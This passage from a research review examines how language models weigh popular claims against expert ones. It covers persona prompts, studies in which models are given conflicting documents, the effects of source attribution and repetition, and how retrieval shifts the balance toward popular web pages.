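This is weaker evidence about disputed questions, because most exam questions have no popular alternative to the correct answer. An exam's layout also already makes textbook-like text likely, so an expert persona adds little information about who is writing. Of the 27 tasks, only TruthfulQA is mainly about popular misconceptions, and for most of its questions the correct account is easy to find in popular text. A persona might make more difference with a casual question about being right-brained, where the model could plausibly give either the popular answer or the expert one.

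### The public's answer and the specialists' answer

A more direct test would be to ask one model a question plainly, then ask it how most people would answer and how specialists would, and compare its answers with surveys of both groups. Several studies have done parts of this.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) had a model judge answers about dietetics and mental health, and compared its judgments with those of laypeople and specialists. With a standard prompt, the model agreed with laypeople 80% of the time in both fields, more often than it agreed with specialists. With an expert persona, its agreement with laypeople fell to 76% and its agreement with specialists rose. The shift is small but in the expected direction. However, the model was judging answers rather than writing them. The persona could have changed both figures by making the model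 favor technical wording, without changing which claims it accepted.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) gave models questions about contracts that an earlier study had put to laypeople and legal professionals. The models answered in assigned personas, so the results don't show how they answer by default. Their answers followed the pattern typical of laypeople, who find hidden fees unfair but still expect a court to enforce the contract. Most of the models were closer to the laypeople than to the professionals. Repeating the questions with a lawyer's persona would show whether the models had also learned the professionals' view.

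Models can also report what the public believes rather than what is true. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), models estimated how willing people in each country think others are to act on climate change. When given only the country's name, Claude and Llama were off by about 7 to 8 percentage points on average.

None of these studies asked a model for both groups' answers to a factual question on which they disagree. The left-brain item would suit such a test because Macdonald and colleagues measured how many people believe it. If a model could report that most of the public accepts the idea and that neuroscientists reject it, but still endorsed it in reply to a casual question, the problem would be its default answer rather than what it had learned.

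### Documents that contradict each other

A prompt can also supply the claims themselves. Lin distinguishes what a model stores in its parameters from the text in its context. Tests with conflicting documents mostly measure how a model uses that text, especially when the facts are invented, so the model can't have learned them.

In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built a dataset called ConflictingQA from contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages that answered them. They gave models one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and recorded which passage the answer followed. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either made no difference or made models slightly less likely to follow a passage. Adding a line at the top that said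 the text was about the question made them much more likely to follow it. The models are now long out of date. The prompts didn't include web addresses, so the study tested the influence of style and relevance but not of a named source.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested named sources directly. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and attributed them to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals. Thirteen open-weight models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured source preference as

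preference = P(claim | sources named) − P(claim | no sources named)

All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one without. When both claims had sources, the usual order of preference was government, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. This order stayed mostly the same when the models could also answer that the question "can't be answered".

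This ranking compares institutions rather than competence, and the four types of source did not include journal papers or specialists. When Schuster and colleagues gave some of the individuals academic titles, most models favoured those individuals only slightly. Newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers also had an advantage, which could work against a little-known specialist.

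### Repetition against credibility

The researchers then set a government source against social media in three arrangements that gave the social media claim extra support. The table shows how far each arrangement moved the 13 models' preference on average.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change (percentage points) | Claim the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the claim | 33.9 | Social media |
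| One user, with the same claim shown twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two users, named together above a single copy | 6.2 | Government |

The models responded mainly to repetition of the text. They gave a second user little weight unless the text appeared again, and gave one user's repeated text almost as much weight as two users' separate copies. Following two users who agree could be reasonable, since two independent witnesses are better evidence than one, but the same person repeating a claim adds no evidence.

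The researchers then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This moved the models back towards the government source, more so when one user had repeated a claim than when two users agreed. In most cases, it still did not consistently restore the original order.

Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same probabilities with and without repeated text, and combined this with an instruction to consider credibility. When government and social media sources disagreed, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. They haven't shown that this carries over to realistic documents, which differ in style and plausibility, or to models that reason before answering.

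### Telling a model to ignore a source

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tried a more realistic format in *The SMeL Test*. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of particular websites, and labelled each with a web address. The prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often models failed when the untrustworthy source was a site for fan fiction (amateur stories about existing characters and settings).

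| Model | Only the fan fiction had an answer | Encyclopaedia Britannica gave a different answer | Fan fiction's claim appeared in a factual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

In the first task, the models should have said they didn't know, but most repeated the story's figure nearly every time. They did much better when a reliable source contradicted the figure, and the reasoning models (all but GPT-4o) did especially well. The models could therefore act on differences between sources. In summaries, where the sources complemented each other, o3 included the fan fiction's claim almost half the time.

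When asked separately, the models could identify the more reliable sources. Gemini sometimes expressed caution about a source early in its reasoning but still used the source's claim. So a model can learn that specialists are more reliable than bloggers and still not apply this when it writes an answer. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

More recent evidence suggests that general instructions still have limited effects, at least on smaller models. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting passages from ConflictingQA and measured the share of statements in their answers that some passages supported and others contradicted. A statement that acknowledged both sides could avoid being counted. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the share was 51.3% with an ordinary prompt and 50.2% with the strongest instruction to balance the evidence.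 For Qwen3-32B, that instruction raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%. Because the score measures balance rather than the weight given to experts, an answer that rightly followed the specialists and ignored a few bad web pages could score poorly.

Supplied text can also displace facts that a model has learned. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, chose 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context reduced its accuracy to 33.8%. In a further test, simulated participants in a discussion gave a wrong answer before the model replied. As the number of these participants increased, accuracy fell from 76% to 60% on facts where the model was weak on related facts, and from 90% to 80% where it was strong on them. A specialist's conclusion may therefore be easier to displace if the model has learned it without the research behind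 it.

Together these experiments show that repetition can outweigh credibility within a prompt. This resembles the effect of volume in training, but doesn't prove that volume outweighs expertise there too, because models can copy directly from a prompt, whereas training adjusts their parameters over many documents. Exact copies had a strong effect in the prompts but taught a model much less than paraphrases did in the fine-tuning experiments by Berglund and colleagues. In training, models can also learn to rely on a source because it agrees with other text, but they can't learn this from two conflicting tables in a prompt.

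### Retrieval as a change of weights

Many assistants search the web or a database and put the results in the prompt before answering. This method, called retrieval, can give a few documents far more influence than they had in training. Collins and colleagues used a similar method to make ChatGPT give fringe accounts of physics. Specialist papers could presumably move answers toward the expert view, but the experiment didn't test this.

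The effect of retrieval on the balance depends on which pages the search returns. In the invented corpus from the theory section, journal papers made up 5% of the passages, and 66.5% of all passages asserted claim A. If a search returns ten pages, two of them journal papers, and both papers and popular pages assert A as often as they do in the corpus, the papers' share quadruples, but on average about 58% of the results still assert A. A model that followed the majority of the pages would give the specialists' answer only if at least four of the ten were papers.

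The searches by Wan and colleagues give a rough idea of the balance between popular and expert pages in real search results. Among pages from the five most common types of web address, 527 were on .com sites, 175 on .org, 59 on .gov, 57 on .edu and 12 on .net. The address is an imperfect guide to the kind of page, because some publishers put journals on .com sites and the .gov pages may include research papers. The researchers also searched for both sides of each question, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. But if most of the .com pages were popular, the search results of a model with web access would have much the same imbalance as its training text.

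Favouring relevant pages may make the imbalance worse. A lifestyle page titled "Are you left-brained or right-brained?" matches a user's question almost word for word, while a paper on the lateralisation of brain networks may contain neither term. A search engine that ranks pages by similarity to the question would favour the lifestyle page, and the models that Wan and colleagues tested would then give it even more weight.

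Restricting a search to journals removes the popular pages but doesn't guarantee careful expert judgment. On learning styles, Newton found that about nine in ten recent papers endorsed the idea or took it for granted, so ten papers chosen at random would probably include only one that didn't. It would be more useful to search for reviews that test whether matching teaching to learning styles improves results, but whoever designs the search has to know to look for that evidence.
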